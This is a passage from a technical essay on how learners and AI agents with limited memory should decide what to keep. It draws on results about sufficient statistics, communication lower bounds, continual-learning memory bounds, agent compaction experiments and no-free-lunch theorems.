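| *B* only | 1/8 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| *A* and *B* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These figures assume an agent that makes the best use of the information it has. Lin and colleagues also consider an agent that uses a default plan whenever either fact is missing. Its risk stays at 3/8 even with *A* in memory, so a test of that agent would suggest that *A* is worthless.

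*A* and *B* tie because the weights are equal. If mistakes on Quince, Rue and the release have weights *w*_Q, *w*_R and *w*_V, then keeping *A* gives a risk of *w*_R/2 + *w*_V/4, and keeping *B* gives *w*_Q/2 + *w*_V/4. The first risk minus the second is (*w*_R − *w*_Q)/2. With weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, the risks are 0.325 for *A* and 0.175 for *B*. The two facts are the same as before and the agent needs them just as often, but to choose between them it has to know how serious each later mistake will be.

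The agent could also use its one bit to record whether both facts are true, which would let it always decide the release correctly. It would treat both projects as unfinished whenever the bit is "no", so it would be wrong about each project in one case in four overall. With the original weights, the risk is 1/8, half of what storing *A* or *B* alone gives. But if only Quince ends up mattering, this bit gives a risk of 1/4, while storing *A* gives a risk of 0. A summary chosen for the expected task can therefore be worse than a single fact if the task changes.

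### The smallest memory that is enough for every game

John Wentworth's theorem, mentioned in the last section, is about a learner that must do well at many possible later tasks. He presented it in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) to repair a 1970 result by Conant and Ashby. They claimed that any regulator, meaning anything that acts to control an outcome, must be a model of the system it controls if it is as successful and as simple as possible. Wentworth objects that their proof shows much less. It assumes that the regulator sees the system's state perfectly. Under their definition, the regulator is a model if that state determines its output, so a device that only copies its input would qualify.

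In Wentworth's version, information arrives in two rounds:

1. The learner observes data *X*, which carry information about a system *S*.
2. It keeps a summary *M* of *X* and loses the rest.
3. A second piece of data, *Y*, arrives and determines which "game" the learner will play, meaning which decision problem about *S* it faces.
4. The learner acts, using only *M* and *Y*.

The learner must act optimally in every game, and *M* must contain as little information as possible. Wentworth also requires that whenever two values of *X* lead to different probabilities for *S*, the best play differs between them in at least one game.

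The proof has two halves. If two values of *X* give the same probabilities for *S*, they pose the same problem in every game, so the same play is optimal for both and the smallest *M* doesn't distinguish them. If they give different probabilities, some game calls for different play, so *M* must distinguish them. The smallest optimal *M* therefore separates exactly those histories that lead to different posteriors over *S*. In other words, it is the posterior in some encoding. (Wentworth assumes for simplicity that only one optimal policy exists, and argues that the conclusion survives without this.)

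The pump-replacement decision shows how the richness condition works. Suppose one history makes it 60% likely that a pump is worn and another makes it 83% likely. If replacing a sound pump and leaving a worn one always cost the same, the manager should replace the pump in both cases, and the learner can store a single bit for "more likely worn than not". If replacing a sound pump might instead cost 7 and leaving a worn one 3, the manager should replace only above 70%, so the learner has to tell the two histories apart. If the costs could take any values, some threshold lies between any two different probabilities, so the learner must store the exact probability.

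This result strongly supports the case for a fixed criterion, because the rule "keep the posterior" works without any odds for the later games. But Wentworth fixes both the system variable *S* and the set of games before *X* arrives. If *S* is only the bias of a coin with independent tosses, the smallest optimal memory is again the count of heads. If *S* includes the type of coin, the memory must hold more. If *S* includes the result of every toss, the posterior is as detailed as the record, so the learner can't compress the record at all. The theorem also doesn't rank second-best memories for a learner without room for the posterior.

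The conditions of the two-round theorem fit a note-taker or an AI agent much better than a thermostat, which doesn't meet them because it always plays the same game and has no need to carry data forward. Some readers doubt that such theorems describe anything practical, and a commenter on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025), which extends a weaker version of Wentworth's result, pointed out that a thermostat regulates a room without modelling anything.

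### Unknown demand as ordinary uncertainty

A defender of a fixed criterion can accept all of this and still deny that memory poses a special problem. A farmer plants before knowing the weather, and an insurer sets premiums before knowing the claims. The usual advice to both is to assign probabilities to what may happen and choose the action with the highest expected value. A learner could treat later questions the same way. It can adopt the rule "keep whatever has the highest expected value" at the start, and the resulting rankings will change with its probabilities.

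Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Heuristics*, develop this view for AI agents. They criticise rules such as deleting old or seldom-matched items, because an item's value may appear only many conversations later. In their framework, the agent chooses memory actions to maximise

E[ Σₜ γᵗ C(Sₜ, Aₜ, Wₜ₊₁) ].

Here Sₜ is the agent's situation at step *t*, including what it has stored, and Aₜ is what it reads, adds or deletes. Wₜ₊₁ is the information that arrives afterwards, including questions. C is the resulting net benefit, and γ discounts later benefits. The agent estimates the long-term value of each proposed addition or deletion, and how uncertain that estimate is. A final step can then block a deletion that looks useful if the agent understands its consequences poorly. Sun and colleagues present this as a way to frame the problem, without an algorithm or experiment.

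Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Remember the Decision, Not the Description*, go further and derive what a memory should keep. They allow the agent *K* memory states and measure the damage from forgetting by how much worse its decisions become. For a given question, several histories can share one state with a loss of at most *ε* exactly when one action is within *ε* of the best for each of them. Whether two conversations can share a state therefore depends on whether one answer suits both, however similar or different the conversations look.

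The condition applies to the whole group, not just to pairs. Suppose actions 1 and 2 suit the first history, 2 and 3 suit the second, and 1 and 3 suit the third. Any two of these histories can share a state, but all three can't. This is part of why good grouping is difficult. Zou and colleagues prove that deciding whether *K* states can achieve a given loss is NP-complete, even for an agent that knows the value of every action in every case. They also prove that when *K* states are too few, part of the worst-case loss over *T* decisions grows in proportion to *T*, and more experience can't remove it.

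The DeMem method splits a memory state only when feedback shows that the cases in it need different answers. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, it scored 91.1% with the language model GPT-4o-mini, against 88.8% for the best competing system. Results varied by about four points between runs, so this lead is weak evidence that DeMem is better. The difference was clearer in how much of the evidence the agent needed was available when it answered. DeMem recovered 83% of that evidence, while a search based on similarity of description recovered 66% within the same budget.

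These results support judging a memory by the decisions it allows. But DeMem's encoder takes both the history and the current question as input when it picks a memory state, so the results don't show that an agent can choose what to store before it knows the question. An agent that commits earlier can safely merge two histories only if, for each question that may come, some action is good enough for both. Otherwise it has to weigh the questions against one another.

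### What the reply must assume

The expected-value reply succeeds when the odds are known. Lin and colleagues consider an agent that can keep only one of two independent facts, *A* and *B*, each as likely to be true as false. It will then face one question, which is about *A* with probability *p* and otherwise about *B*. If the agent keeps *A*, it has to guess only when the question is about *B*, so its error rate is (1 − *p*)/2. If it keeps *B*, the rate is *p*/2. When *p* = 0.8, the error rate is 10% for keeping *A* and 40% for keeping *B*, and no other one-bit memory does better than 10%.

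The reply also covers an agent that is unsure of the odds but has sensible beliefs about them. If *p* is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, the chance that the question concerns *A* is 0.5, and the agent can use that figure. Lin and colleagues show that if the agent knows only that *p* lies between 0.2 and 0.8, keeping *A* could be anything from 30 points better than keeping *B* to 30 points worse. The agent then can't rank the two without a further commitment, such as a probability for each value of *p* or a rule to guard against the worst case. A cautious agent could record whether both facts are true, which would give it a 25% error rate for either question, whatever the odds. This protects it from a bad guess about *p*, but it still has to know that the question will be about *A* or *B*.

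If the learner's odds are wrong, its ranking may be wrong too, as it was for the note-taker who kept only the budget. But an agent that believes *p* is 0.8 keeps *A*, which is still the right choice if the true value is 0.6. The reply therefore holds only if the learner's errors are too small to change the ranking, or if the learner notices them before it has deleted much of value. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a deletion at the first step may cause a mistake only at the hundredth, which makes the value of keeping an item hard to learn. They also write that an agent returns to "the brittle behavior of heuristics" if it underestimates the risk of deletion, and that its memory stagnates if it overestimates the risk.

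An unforeseen question creates a different difficulty, because the agent hasn't assigned it any probability. Suppose the history of the Quince project also records which supplier provided a component. If no question on the agent's list concerns suppliers, that detail has an expected value of zero and would be among the first the agent discards. The agent could reserve, say, 5% of its probability for "a question I haven't thought of", much as the open-minded Bayesian does for new hypotheses. But to rank the supplier's name against other details, it also has to estimate how useful each would be for such a question. If it gives every item of the same size the same bonus, the ranking doesn't change. If it gives some items a larger bonus, it is assuming that certain kinds of detail, such as the order of events or the source of a part, tend to be useful for questions that nobody has asked yet.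 That assumption may be a good one, but the agent has to supply it, because maximising expected value can't produce it.

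## How much must be kept when any question may come

A learner that can't assign probabilities to later questions can list the ones it might face and calculate how much memory would guarantee a right answer to every one. Mehrotra and colleagues do this by counting histories. Two histories can share a retained state only if every allowed later question has the same answer after both. Otherwise the learner would give the same answer to some question after both histories and be wrong after one.

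Let *F*(*x*, *u*) be the correct response to a later input *u* after history *x*. Histories *x* and *x*′ are equivalent if *F*(*x*, *u*) = *F*(*x*′, *u*) for every allowed *u*. If this sorts the possible histories into *N* groups, the learner needs log₂ *N* bits, rounded up to a whole number. That is also enough, because the learner can number the groups and store the number of the group its history belongs to.

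Mehrotra and colleagues illustrate the rule with a programming agent that is investigating a time-zone bug. The agent may have explored the code in any of six ways. It now has only to name the file to edit and decide whether a function should return a time with a zone attached ("aware") or without one ("naive"). Two histories lead to the file dates.py and "aware", so they can share a retained state. Another leads to dates.py and "naive", so it has to stay separate. The six histories give four different pairs of answers, so the agent needs log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If someone might also ask which route the agent took, it would have to distinguish all six histories, which would take three bits.

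The number of bits an agent must keep therefore depends on what Mehrotra and colleagues call the workload contract, an advance statement of the possible histories, the later inputs, the correct outputs and any other sources the agent can consult. Suppose the agent has seen sixteen four-digit numbers. Each has 10,000 possible values, so it takes about 13.3 bits to store. If the only later question is what the largest number was, about 13.3 bits are enough. If someone may ask for any of the sixteen by its label, the agent needs about 213.

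A question that sounds like a request for a summary can require just as much memory. If the agent may be asked to add any two of the numbers, it must be able to give *a* + *b*, *a* + *c* and *b* + *c*. Adding the first two sums, subtracting the third and halving the result gives *a*, and the other numbers follow in the same way. A memory that can give the sum of any pair therefore holds enough information to recover all the numbers.

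### One position in a thousand

Computer scientists study the simplest case of this problem under the name INDEX. Alice holds *n* random bits and sends a single message to Bob, who must then report the bit at a position that Alice doesn't know. The message represents the stored information. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) gives the intuition that Alice has to send her whole input because she doesn't know which bit Bob wants. If Bob could speak first, he could name one of 1,000 positions in about 10 bits, and Alice could reply with 1 bit. Similarly, a learner that knows the position before it sees the data has to store only 1 bit.

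Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the smallest summary that lets an AI agent answer a declared set of questions at a given error rate is exactly as long as the shortest message in the matching one-way communication problem. Known results about such messages therefore apply to compaction. Tirmazi and colleagues also point out that a single compaction is the easiest case, since later ones work from the shortened record and can only lose more.

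Tolerating some errors reduces the memory required, but by less than one might expect. Ambainis, Nayak and colleagues, in *Dense Quantum Coding and a Lower Bound for 1-way Quantum Automata*, prove that a memory from which a reader can recover any one of *n* bits with error rate *e* needs at least (1 − *H*(*e*))*n* bits. Here *H*(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*) is the binary entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain someone remains about a yes-or-no answer that is wrong with probability *e*. It is 0 when the answer is always right and 1 when the answer is no better than a coin toss. The proof has four steps:

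1. The *n* random bits start with *n* bits of uncertainty. A memory of *m* bits can remove at most *m* of them, so at least *n* − *m* remain.
2. Suppose the reader uses the memory to guess every position. Each guess is wrong with probability at most *e*, so it leaves at most *H*(*e*) bits of uncertainty about the true value.
3. The uncertainty about the whole string is at most the sum of the uncertainties about its positions, which is at most *nH*(*e*).
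4. Therefore *n* − *m* ≤ *nH*(*e*), which rearranges to *m* ≥ (1 − *H*(*e*))*n*.

For *n* = 1,000 and *e* = 0.1, *H*(*e*) is 0.469, so the learner needs about 531 bits. Ambainis and colleagues also show that a learner can come close to this limit. It uses a numbered list of strings, chosen so that every possible history is near one of them, and stores the number of the nearest string. Shuffling then spreads the errors evenly over the positions. A simpler learner that copies some of the bits exactly and guesses the rest needs 800 bits for the same error rate.

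| Error rate | Minimum memory for 1,000 bits | Memory if the learner copies some bits and guesses the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 919 | 980 |
| 10% | 531 | 800 |
| 25% | 189 | 500 |
| 40% | 29 | 200 |

Memories made of quantum bits are subject to the same limit, as *Optimal lower bounds for quantum automata and random access codes* proves.

The formula also implies that a learner with a memory of fixed size must be wrong more often as experience grows. With 531 bits of memory, it must be wrong at least 10% of the time after seeing 1,000 random bits, about 37% after 10,000 and about 46% after 100,000. No criterion can prevent this if every position is equally likely to be asked about. The learner in this example knows those odds, so the errors come from its small memory rather than from a poor ranking of the bits. INDEX therefore supports only the first premise of the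 case against a fixed criterion, that a small memory must lose some differences between histories.

### Tasks that arrive one after another

A learner that trains on a sequence of tasks has a similar problem, because it must find parameters that suit the newest task without spoiling performance on the old ones. In *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe judge performance on each task by a pass-or-fail test, such as whether the average error is below some threshold. They call a learner optimal if, for any allowed sequence of tasks, its current parameters always pass on every task so far. They also require it to treat two tasks alike if the same parameter settings pass on both.

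Their definition of perfect memory groups together the parameter settings that succeed on exactly the same tasks. A learner has perfect memory if it can reconstruct at least one setting from every group that the tasks so far have not ruled out. The definition doesn't require the learner to store its data.

Suppose a learner has one parameter, and any value from 10 to 20 passes the first task. The learner picks 15. On the second task, values from 18 to 25 pass. If the learner stored only 15, it can't determine whether 18 would pass the first task. If it also stored the endpoints 10 and 20, it can choose a value from 18 to 20, which passes both tasks.

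Perfect memory takes only two numbers here because the acceptable values form an interval. With many parameters, the acceptable region can have a complicated shape that takes far more memory to describe. Knoblauch and his co-authors prove that, under mild conditions, an optimal learner must have perfect memory if the allowed tasks are varied enough that, for any group of settings, some sequence of tasks rules out every setting outside it. Wentworth's theorem about memory similarly requires some game to call for different play whenever two histories lead to different beliefs.

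The other half of their result is that optimal continual learning is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently in general. They argue that an optimal learner must be able to tell whether two regions of acceptable settings overlap, which they say is NP-hard even for polytopes, shapes with flat sides. Their example is a linear model whose predictions must all fall within a fixed tolerance. But this example is easier than they suggest for a learner that keeps all its data. Each data point gives two linear inequalities, and linear programming can find a setting that satisfies them all, or show that none exists, in polynomial time. The memory requirement is therefore the more important half for linear models. The paper uses that requirement to explain why methods that replay old examples tend to forget less than methods that only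 restrain changes to the weights.

Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, work out how fast the memory has to grow. Their learner can draw unlimited examples from each task while the task lasts, but afterwards it has only its memory. At least one hypothesis in a known class fits all the tasks. Let *k* be the number of tasks, *b* the number of bits in an example, *ε* the permitted error on each task and *d* the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible the hypotheses are. Writing down one hypothesis takes about *db* bits. The paper proves that for some classes the learner needs memory proportional to *kdb*/*ε*, so learning the tasks together saves no memory.

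A single hypothesis of about *db* bits would be enough at the end, but a simplified version of their construction shows why the learner can't use it earlier. A learner visits 50 workshops with 20 machines each, and in each workshop it sees one safe setting for every machine. The last task then shows it many unsafe settings from workshop 17. The 20 settings it saw there were the only safe ones, while in every other workshop all settings are safe. The final rule needs only those 20 settings. But the learner could not know in advance which workshop would matter, just as the position is not known in advance in INDEX, so it had to keep all 1,000. It could instead memorise the unsafe settings, but the proof includes so many of them that this takes as much memory.

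On a second visit, the learner knows that it needs workshop 17 and can copy down the 20 settings when it gets there. Chen and colleagues prove that a learner that may go through the whole sequence *c* times needs only about (*k*/*ε*)^(2/*c*) × *db* bits, apart from smaller factors. With 1,000 tasks and a permitted error of 10%, *k*/*ε* is 10,000, so four passes need about 100 times the memory of one hypothesis, and eight passes need about 10 times. On each pass, their algorithm concentrates on examples that its earlier attempts got wrong. It doesn't store these examples, because it can draw new ones from the tasks. At the end, it takes a majority vote among the attempts.

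The saving requires a learner that may combine hypotheses in this way. A learner that must end with a single hypothesis from the original class still needs roughly *kdb*/(*c*³*ε*) bits, so extra passes help it much less. Repeated passes also require the old tasks to be available. A robot or self-driving car may routinely return to similar surroundings, as Chen and colleagues point out, but a note-taker can't attend the same meeting twice.

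### When the tasks have something in common

The linear growth result applies to certain classes of hypotheses, and later work has found cases where a fixed amount of memory is enough. Peng, Giampouras and Vidal (2023), in *The Ideal Continual Learner*, assume that at least one parameter setting is best for every task. Their learner keeps the set of settings that are best for all tasks so far, and each new task can only shrink this set. They argue that a learner must keep the entire set or equivalent information, because a later task may need any member of it.

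Linear regression predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Here the set of solutions is a point, a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent, so the learner can describe it by storing one solution and the directions in which that solution can move without making any past prediction worse. The storage does not grow with the number of tasks. Peng and his co-authors call the learner "ideal" because nobody can yet compute the full set for learners in general.

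*PMF-CL* (2026) drops the assumption of a shared best setting and allows the tasks to conflict. Its memory grows with the square of the number of parameters but doesn't depend on the number of tasks. In experiments on linear regression, the method reached the same solution as training on all the tasks together. This is possible because the total squared error in linear regression is a quadratic function of the parameters, so the learner can add each new task's coefficients to the running totals. For 100 parameters, the totals take up about 5,000 numbers. They are a sufficient statistic, like the count of heads, so they have the same weakness. If the relationship turns out to be curved, they may not contain what the learner needs to fit the curve.

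These cases also limit a broader claim in *Context Channel Capacity* (2026), that no learner that carries forward only its current state can combine three properties:

- It forgets nothing.
- It updates using only its previous state and the newest data.
- Its number of parameters stays bounded.

The linear learner of Peng and colleagues has all three when the tasks share a best setting, so the claim can hold only for tasks that don't share one. *Context Channel Capacity* itself makes an exception for hypernetworks, which generate a separate set of parameters for each task. But the hypernetwork is trained jointly beforehand and then fixed, so it doesn't have to learn the tasks one after another.

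### Agents with too little room

Mehrotra and colleagues tested how closely language models follow the counting rule. In their lookup task, an agent received 16 labelled four-digit values and then 48 queries, each for one of those values. The researchers controlled how many records the agent could see and didn't let it fetch the others. In a harder task, the agent had to add a new number to two of its 16 most recent results at every step, and it learned which two only at that step.

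| Records available | Share of the 16 | Accuracy on lookup | Accuracy on sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |
| 12 | 75% | 78.1% | 29.2% |
| 8 | 50% | 49.8% | 16.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 19.4% | 8.9% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 9.2% | not tested |

Accuracy on lookup stays close to the share of values still available, as expected if the models can read the values they have and rarely guess a missing four-digit number correctly. Accuracy on the sums falls much more because errors spread. In one run of 64 steps, 19 answers were wrong because an input was missing, and another 26 were wrong because the agent correctly added results that were already wrong. It made no arithmetic mistakes. Two tasks can therefore need similar amounts of memory but lose very different amounts of accuracy when the memory is too small.

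Restoring a lost value corrected every answer in the test described earlier. Mehrotra and colleagues repeated the test with a task where the agent reports the larger of two earlier results. Restoring the lost results raised accuracy from 64.2% to 100%, while adding irrelevant values instead raised it only to 71.4%. Accuracy was fairly high before anything was restored because the agent can still answer correctly when it has lost only the smaller result.

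An agent can sometimes rebuild a missing result from earlier ones, but it may have to rebuild those too. In a simple chain, rebuilding a result took 13 calculations on average. In a densely connected task, it took 45 if the agent reused its intermediate results and about 11 billion if it didn't. In 88 trials where models chose which results to look up, they recovered the missing value in the fewest possible steps 69 times and gave up too early the other 19 times.

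### Room for the right items

The counting rule sets how much an agent needs to store, but the agent still has to choose what to store. Mehrotra and colleagues compared rules for this choice in a setting where most queries concerned a few of the sixteen labels. With room for four values, a fixed rule had the right value stored for only 11.1% of queries, far less often than a rule that dropped the least-used value. A third rule, which dropped the value that had gone unused the longest, reached 43.8%. With room for eight values, the fixed rule rose only to 17.4%, while the two rules based on use reached 68.1% and 67.4%.

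This is weaker evidence against fixed rules than it looks. Four values chosen at random from sixteen would include the right one 25% of the time on average, and eight would include it half the time. The fixed rule did much worse, so it probably kept mostly rarely queried labels. A fixed rule that kept the frequently queried labels would have done well, but its designer would have had to know which labels those were.

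In the task with sums, a rule based on past use failed. Only the sixteen most recent results could come up again. An agent that kept those sixteen was right 93.4% of the time, while an agent with equal room that kept the most recently used results was right 41.0% of the time. The second agent had dropped results that had not been used for a while but could still come up. Restoring them raised its accuracy to 93.4% as well. Without that help, it needed room for 32 results to do about as well.

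In a simulation of another task, the agent alternately stored a new value and recalled an old one, so half of its sixteen latest records were only copies of answers it had already given. A rule that discarded these copies first never lost a needed value, even with room for only eight records. A rule based on recent use lost the needed value in 41.7% of cases. The rule that discarded copies first and the one that kept the latest sixteen results are both fixed criteria, and they worked because their designers knew exactly what the agent could be asked.

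Some models can make reasonable choices about what to store. When Mehrotra and colleagues let models decide what to write in their notes, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 did about ten percentage points better than the rule based on recent use. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did 18 points worse than the rule.

### The questions on the list

A worst-case bound guarantees success on every allowed history and question, including combinations that may never occur. In the task with sums, the agent must keep sixteen results to be safe against every possible sequence of steps. In the sequences the researchers generated, a simulated rule that could see the future needed only twelve. For this reason, Mehrotra and colleagues warn against using the bound to predict whether a particular run will fail. They also estimated how much information 3,592 real runs of a programming agent had to carry at their peak,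 and found no significant link between this amount and failure after controlling for task difficulty and run length.

The worst-case error rate can be much higher than the average, even for two facts. In the earlier example, a record of whether both are true gave an average error rate of 25%. But when the first is true and the second false, the record is "no", and a reader who takes this to mean that both are false is always wrong about the first. Ambainis and colleagues prove that for any one-bit record, there is at least one combination for which the reader will be wrong about one of the facts at least half the time. This may matter little to an agent that rarely encounters that combination.

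A bound for language models has a similar limitation. Most of these models have a KV cache, which stores intermediate values from the text already processed so that the model can refer back to it. *Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers* (Haris and Onak, 2025) constructs an input that places arbitrary bits in the cache, then a query that picks out one of them. Any method that reproduces the model's calculation on all such inputs would therefore solve INDEX, so its memory must grow in proportion to the length of the text, even if approximate results are acceptable. But ordinary text is not a string of random bits, and a model that refers only to the most recent words can drop the rest. Haris and Onak conclude that the most successful compression methods will probably learn the structure of the data.

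A language model may write a poor summary even when it is told what kind of question will follow. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a list of 15,000 items and told it that the only later questions would be whether particular items were on the list. Answers based on its summary were little better than random guesses. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for such questions, made far fewer errors at the same size.

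The counting rule also does not determine which questions belong on the list. If the supplier named in the Quince project's history is one of twenty, allowing a question about it adds up to log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. If the list omits that question, the rule lets the learner merge histories that differ only in the supplier, and the merged state satisfies the bound exactly but does not contain the supplier's name. A learner could avoid this by allowing every possible question about its history, but then no two histories would be equivalent and it would have to keep everything. A learner without room for that has to leave some questions off the list.

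## Assumptions about relevance and general-purpose criteria

A learner that has to leave some questions off its list must judge which ones matter least. It can't make this judgment from the data alone, for a reason that researchers first worked out for the simpler problem of classifying things a learner has not yet seen.

### Why a learner needs a bias

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980) that a learner can't go beyond its examples without an inductive bias, a preference among the conclusions that fit those examples.

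In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) imagine a learner that sorts bowls of oatmeal into tasty and not tasty by temperature, colour and smell, each of which has two values. This gives eight kinds of bowl and 2⁸ = 256 ways to label them. After the learner has tasted six kinds, four labellings still fit, and each of the two untasted kinds is tasty in two of the four. A learner that treats all labellings alike has therefore learned nothing about the kinds it hasn't tasted.

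Riddle (1999) explains in lecture notes that Mitchell's own candidate-elimination algorithm could generalise because it assumed that the right rule joins features with "and", as in "hot and bright". But Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) warn in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* that a learner restricted to a fixed language for describing concepts may be unable to describe or learn a new one. They suggested ways for a learner to extend its language.

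David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem, from the 1990s, shows that all learning algorithms do equally well on inputs outside the training data when every possible labelling is given equal weight. If there are finitely many inputs, each with one of two labels, every algorithm's expected error rate on those inputs is exactly 1/2. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) compares two scientists who choose from the same set of algorithms. One picks the algorithm that does best on data held back for testing, and the other picks the one that does worst. Averaged over all labellings, their predictions are equally good.

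### Eight bits and room for three

The same reasoning applies to memory. Suppose a learner will see eight independent fair bits and can copy three of them, choosing the positions before it sees the values. Someone then asks for one bit, with every position equally likely. The learner has the answer with probability 3/8 and otherwise guesses, so it is right with probability 3/8 + 5/8 × 1/2 = 11/16, or 68.8%. All 56 ways to choose three positions give this figure.

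The choice starts to matter when some questions are more common than others. In the last two rows of the table, half the questions are about one bit, and the rest are divided equally among the other seven.

| Questions | Success if the learner keeps bits 1, 2 and 3 | Success if it keeps bits 6, 7 and 8 |
|---|---|---|
| All bits equally often | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| Bit 1 half the time | 82.1% | 60.7% |
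| Bit 8 half the time | 60.7% | 82.1% |

Knowing that one bit is a favourite does not help a learner that has no idea which bit it is. The learner has a 3/8 chance of holding the favourite, so its overall chance of success is 3/8 × 23/28 + 5/8 × 17/28, which is 11/16 again. Wolpert makes a similar point about algorithms: evidence that the world is non-uniform does not by itself show which algorithm to use.

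A better encoding raises the figure but does not change the conclusion. The learner could divide the bits into groups of three, three and two, then store the majority value of each group of three and one bit from the pair. It would be right 75% of the time, however it assigned the bits to the groups.

For any two different sets of three bits, the first is more useful for some patterns of questions and the second for others. A learner that prefers one set has therefore assumed something about the questions, even if nobody wrote the assumption down, and in this sense every ranking of importance is an inductive bias.

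### Swans and ducklings

Resemblance depends on an assumption, so memory rules that merge similar records and keep the ones that stand out do too, even if they seem to need no assumption about questions. Satosi Watanabe's "theorem of the ugly duckling", which Sterkenburg and Grünwald list as a precursor of the no-free-lunch results, shows this dependence. If every possible subset of *n* distinguishable objects counts as a property that its members share, any two objects have exactly 2ⁿ⁻² properties in common.

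A set of two swans and a duckling has eight subsets. The two swans appear together in two of these, the pair of swans and the whole group. The first swan and the duckling also appear together in two, their own pair and the whole group. By this count, a swan is no more like another swan than like a duckling.

Most people would call "white" a real property and "either the first swan or the duckling" a contrived one. Giving the contrived property less weight makes the swans more alike, but the weights express a view about which differences matter. If two meetings differ only in an engineer's remark about a hot pump, a note-taker who compares decisions and deadlines will find them nearly identical, while one who looks for signs of faults will find them very different.

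### A world with regularities

Few people believe that all labellings, or all questions, are equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe the uniform average as an explicit assumption that learning is impossible. They also deny that the theorems leave all algorithms equally unjustified. Many algorithms take a model as input along with the data, and learning theorists can prove that these algorithms do nearly as well as that model allows. A rule for what to store, such as keeping whatever has the highest expected value, can be justified in the same way, relative to the probabilities someone supplies.

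Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that one general bias, towards simplicity, suits most real data. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in a fixed language that outputs the data. Random data almost never have a short program. At most about one string in a million can be shortened by 21 bits or more, so an average over all possible datasets is almost entirely over data without any pattern. Real datasets, however, compress well. In one experiment, the researchers rearranged tables about advertising clicks and airline delays into images, and networks designed for photographs were still biased towards the correct labels over random ones. They also found that GPT-3, an early large language model, had a strong bias towards number sequences that short formulas can generate. Untrained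 versions with random weights had a similar bias.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that the word "simplicity" hides an assumption. In classical theory, a learner that chooses from a sufficiently limited class of models will provably do about as well on new data as on its training data. Sterkenburg et al. know of no comparable theorem about the simplicity of an individual model, which also depends on the language used to describe the model. The curves sin(*αx*) have only one adjustable number, yet they can separate arbitrarily large sets of points in every possible way.

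They also suggest that datasets may contain simple patterns partly because of how people collect and organise them. If so, success on datasets is weaker evidence about memory, because a learner that decides what to record has to start before anyone has collected and organised the data. A table of airline delays, for example, already omits almost everything that happened at the airport.

Past success can't fully justify a learner's bias either. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, point out that discovering which biases work is itself a learning problem, so the same counting applies to it. They imagine creatures that each compute some function from 19 inputs to 19 outputs. A creature survives the day if it gives the right output for that day's input. If the population starts with every function in equal numbers, the survivors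 of three days each have a 1 in 19 chance of surviving a new input on the fourth. Selection improves these odds only if some functions were more common than others at the start.

Ebtekar and colleagues propose a bias towards what is accessible, meaning what a short program can produce from all the information the learner already has. They prove that an ideal predictor with this bias, a form of Solomonoff induction, can do substantially worse than another method only if that method's code contains extra information about the data. But no computer can run the ideal predictor, and it uses the entire history, so it doesn't help a learner decide what to delete.

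Regularities help a learner with a small memory, because patterned data take up fewer bits. After the learner has used every pattern it can find, it is left with details that have none. A preference for simple data gives it no reason to keep one of these details over another. Unless the learner knows something about the questions it will be asked, it is in the same position as with the eight fair bits.

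### A code that the learner sees once

Researchers have proposed several criteria intended as general-purpose, and a random code is a hard case for all of them. Suppose a manager mentions once to a learner that the office safe opens with 493027. The digits were picked at random, so they take about 20 bits to store and have no connection with anything else in the learner's history. A year later, someone needs to open the safe, and without the code, each guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

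A learner that compresses without loss keeps its whole history in as few bits as it can. To do this, it needs probabilities for what it will observe, because short encodings for common items require longer ones for rare items. In an ideal scheme, an item with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits and one with probability one in a million takes about 20. Ebtekar and colleagues note that any set of probabilities can be turned into a preference for short descriptions this way, so a preference for "simple" descriptions can express almost any preference.

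The learner keeps the code as long as the compressed history fits in storage. Suppose a log contains the entry "sensor normal" 1,000 times, followed by the code. A learner that predicts these entries can store the number of repetitions in about 10 bits and the code in another 20. The code is 0.05% of the text but two-thirds of the compressed record. With room for only 15 bits, the learner must accept some errors and needs another rule to decide which ones. If every wrong character counts the same, it can drop the code and still reproduce more than 99.9% of the log. Schmidhuber would rather store everything, but he also wants learners to seek out data that improve their compression, and random digits never improve it.

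The features that compression favours also change as data accumulate. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict that a network will first rely on simple features, including misleading shortcuts. It will adopt a complex feature only when the feature saves more bits in describing the data than are needed to describe the feature itself. For example, a feature that takes 100 bits to describe and saves one bit per example gives a net saving only after the hundredth example. By then, a learner that kept only the simple feature from its early examples may have deleted evidence for the complex one.

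Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby would keep only information that helps to predict the future. Nemenman (2000) justifies this in *Information Theory and Learning* by noting that acting takes time, so an observation can guide an action only if it carries information about the world at the moment of acting. *Predictive information* is the number of bits that past observations provide about future ones, and it is usually a small part of the record. For example, if every bias of a coin is equally likely at the start, 1,000 tosses provide only four or five bits about all later tosses.

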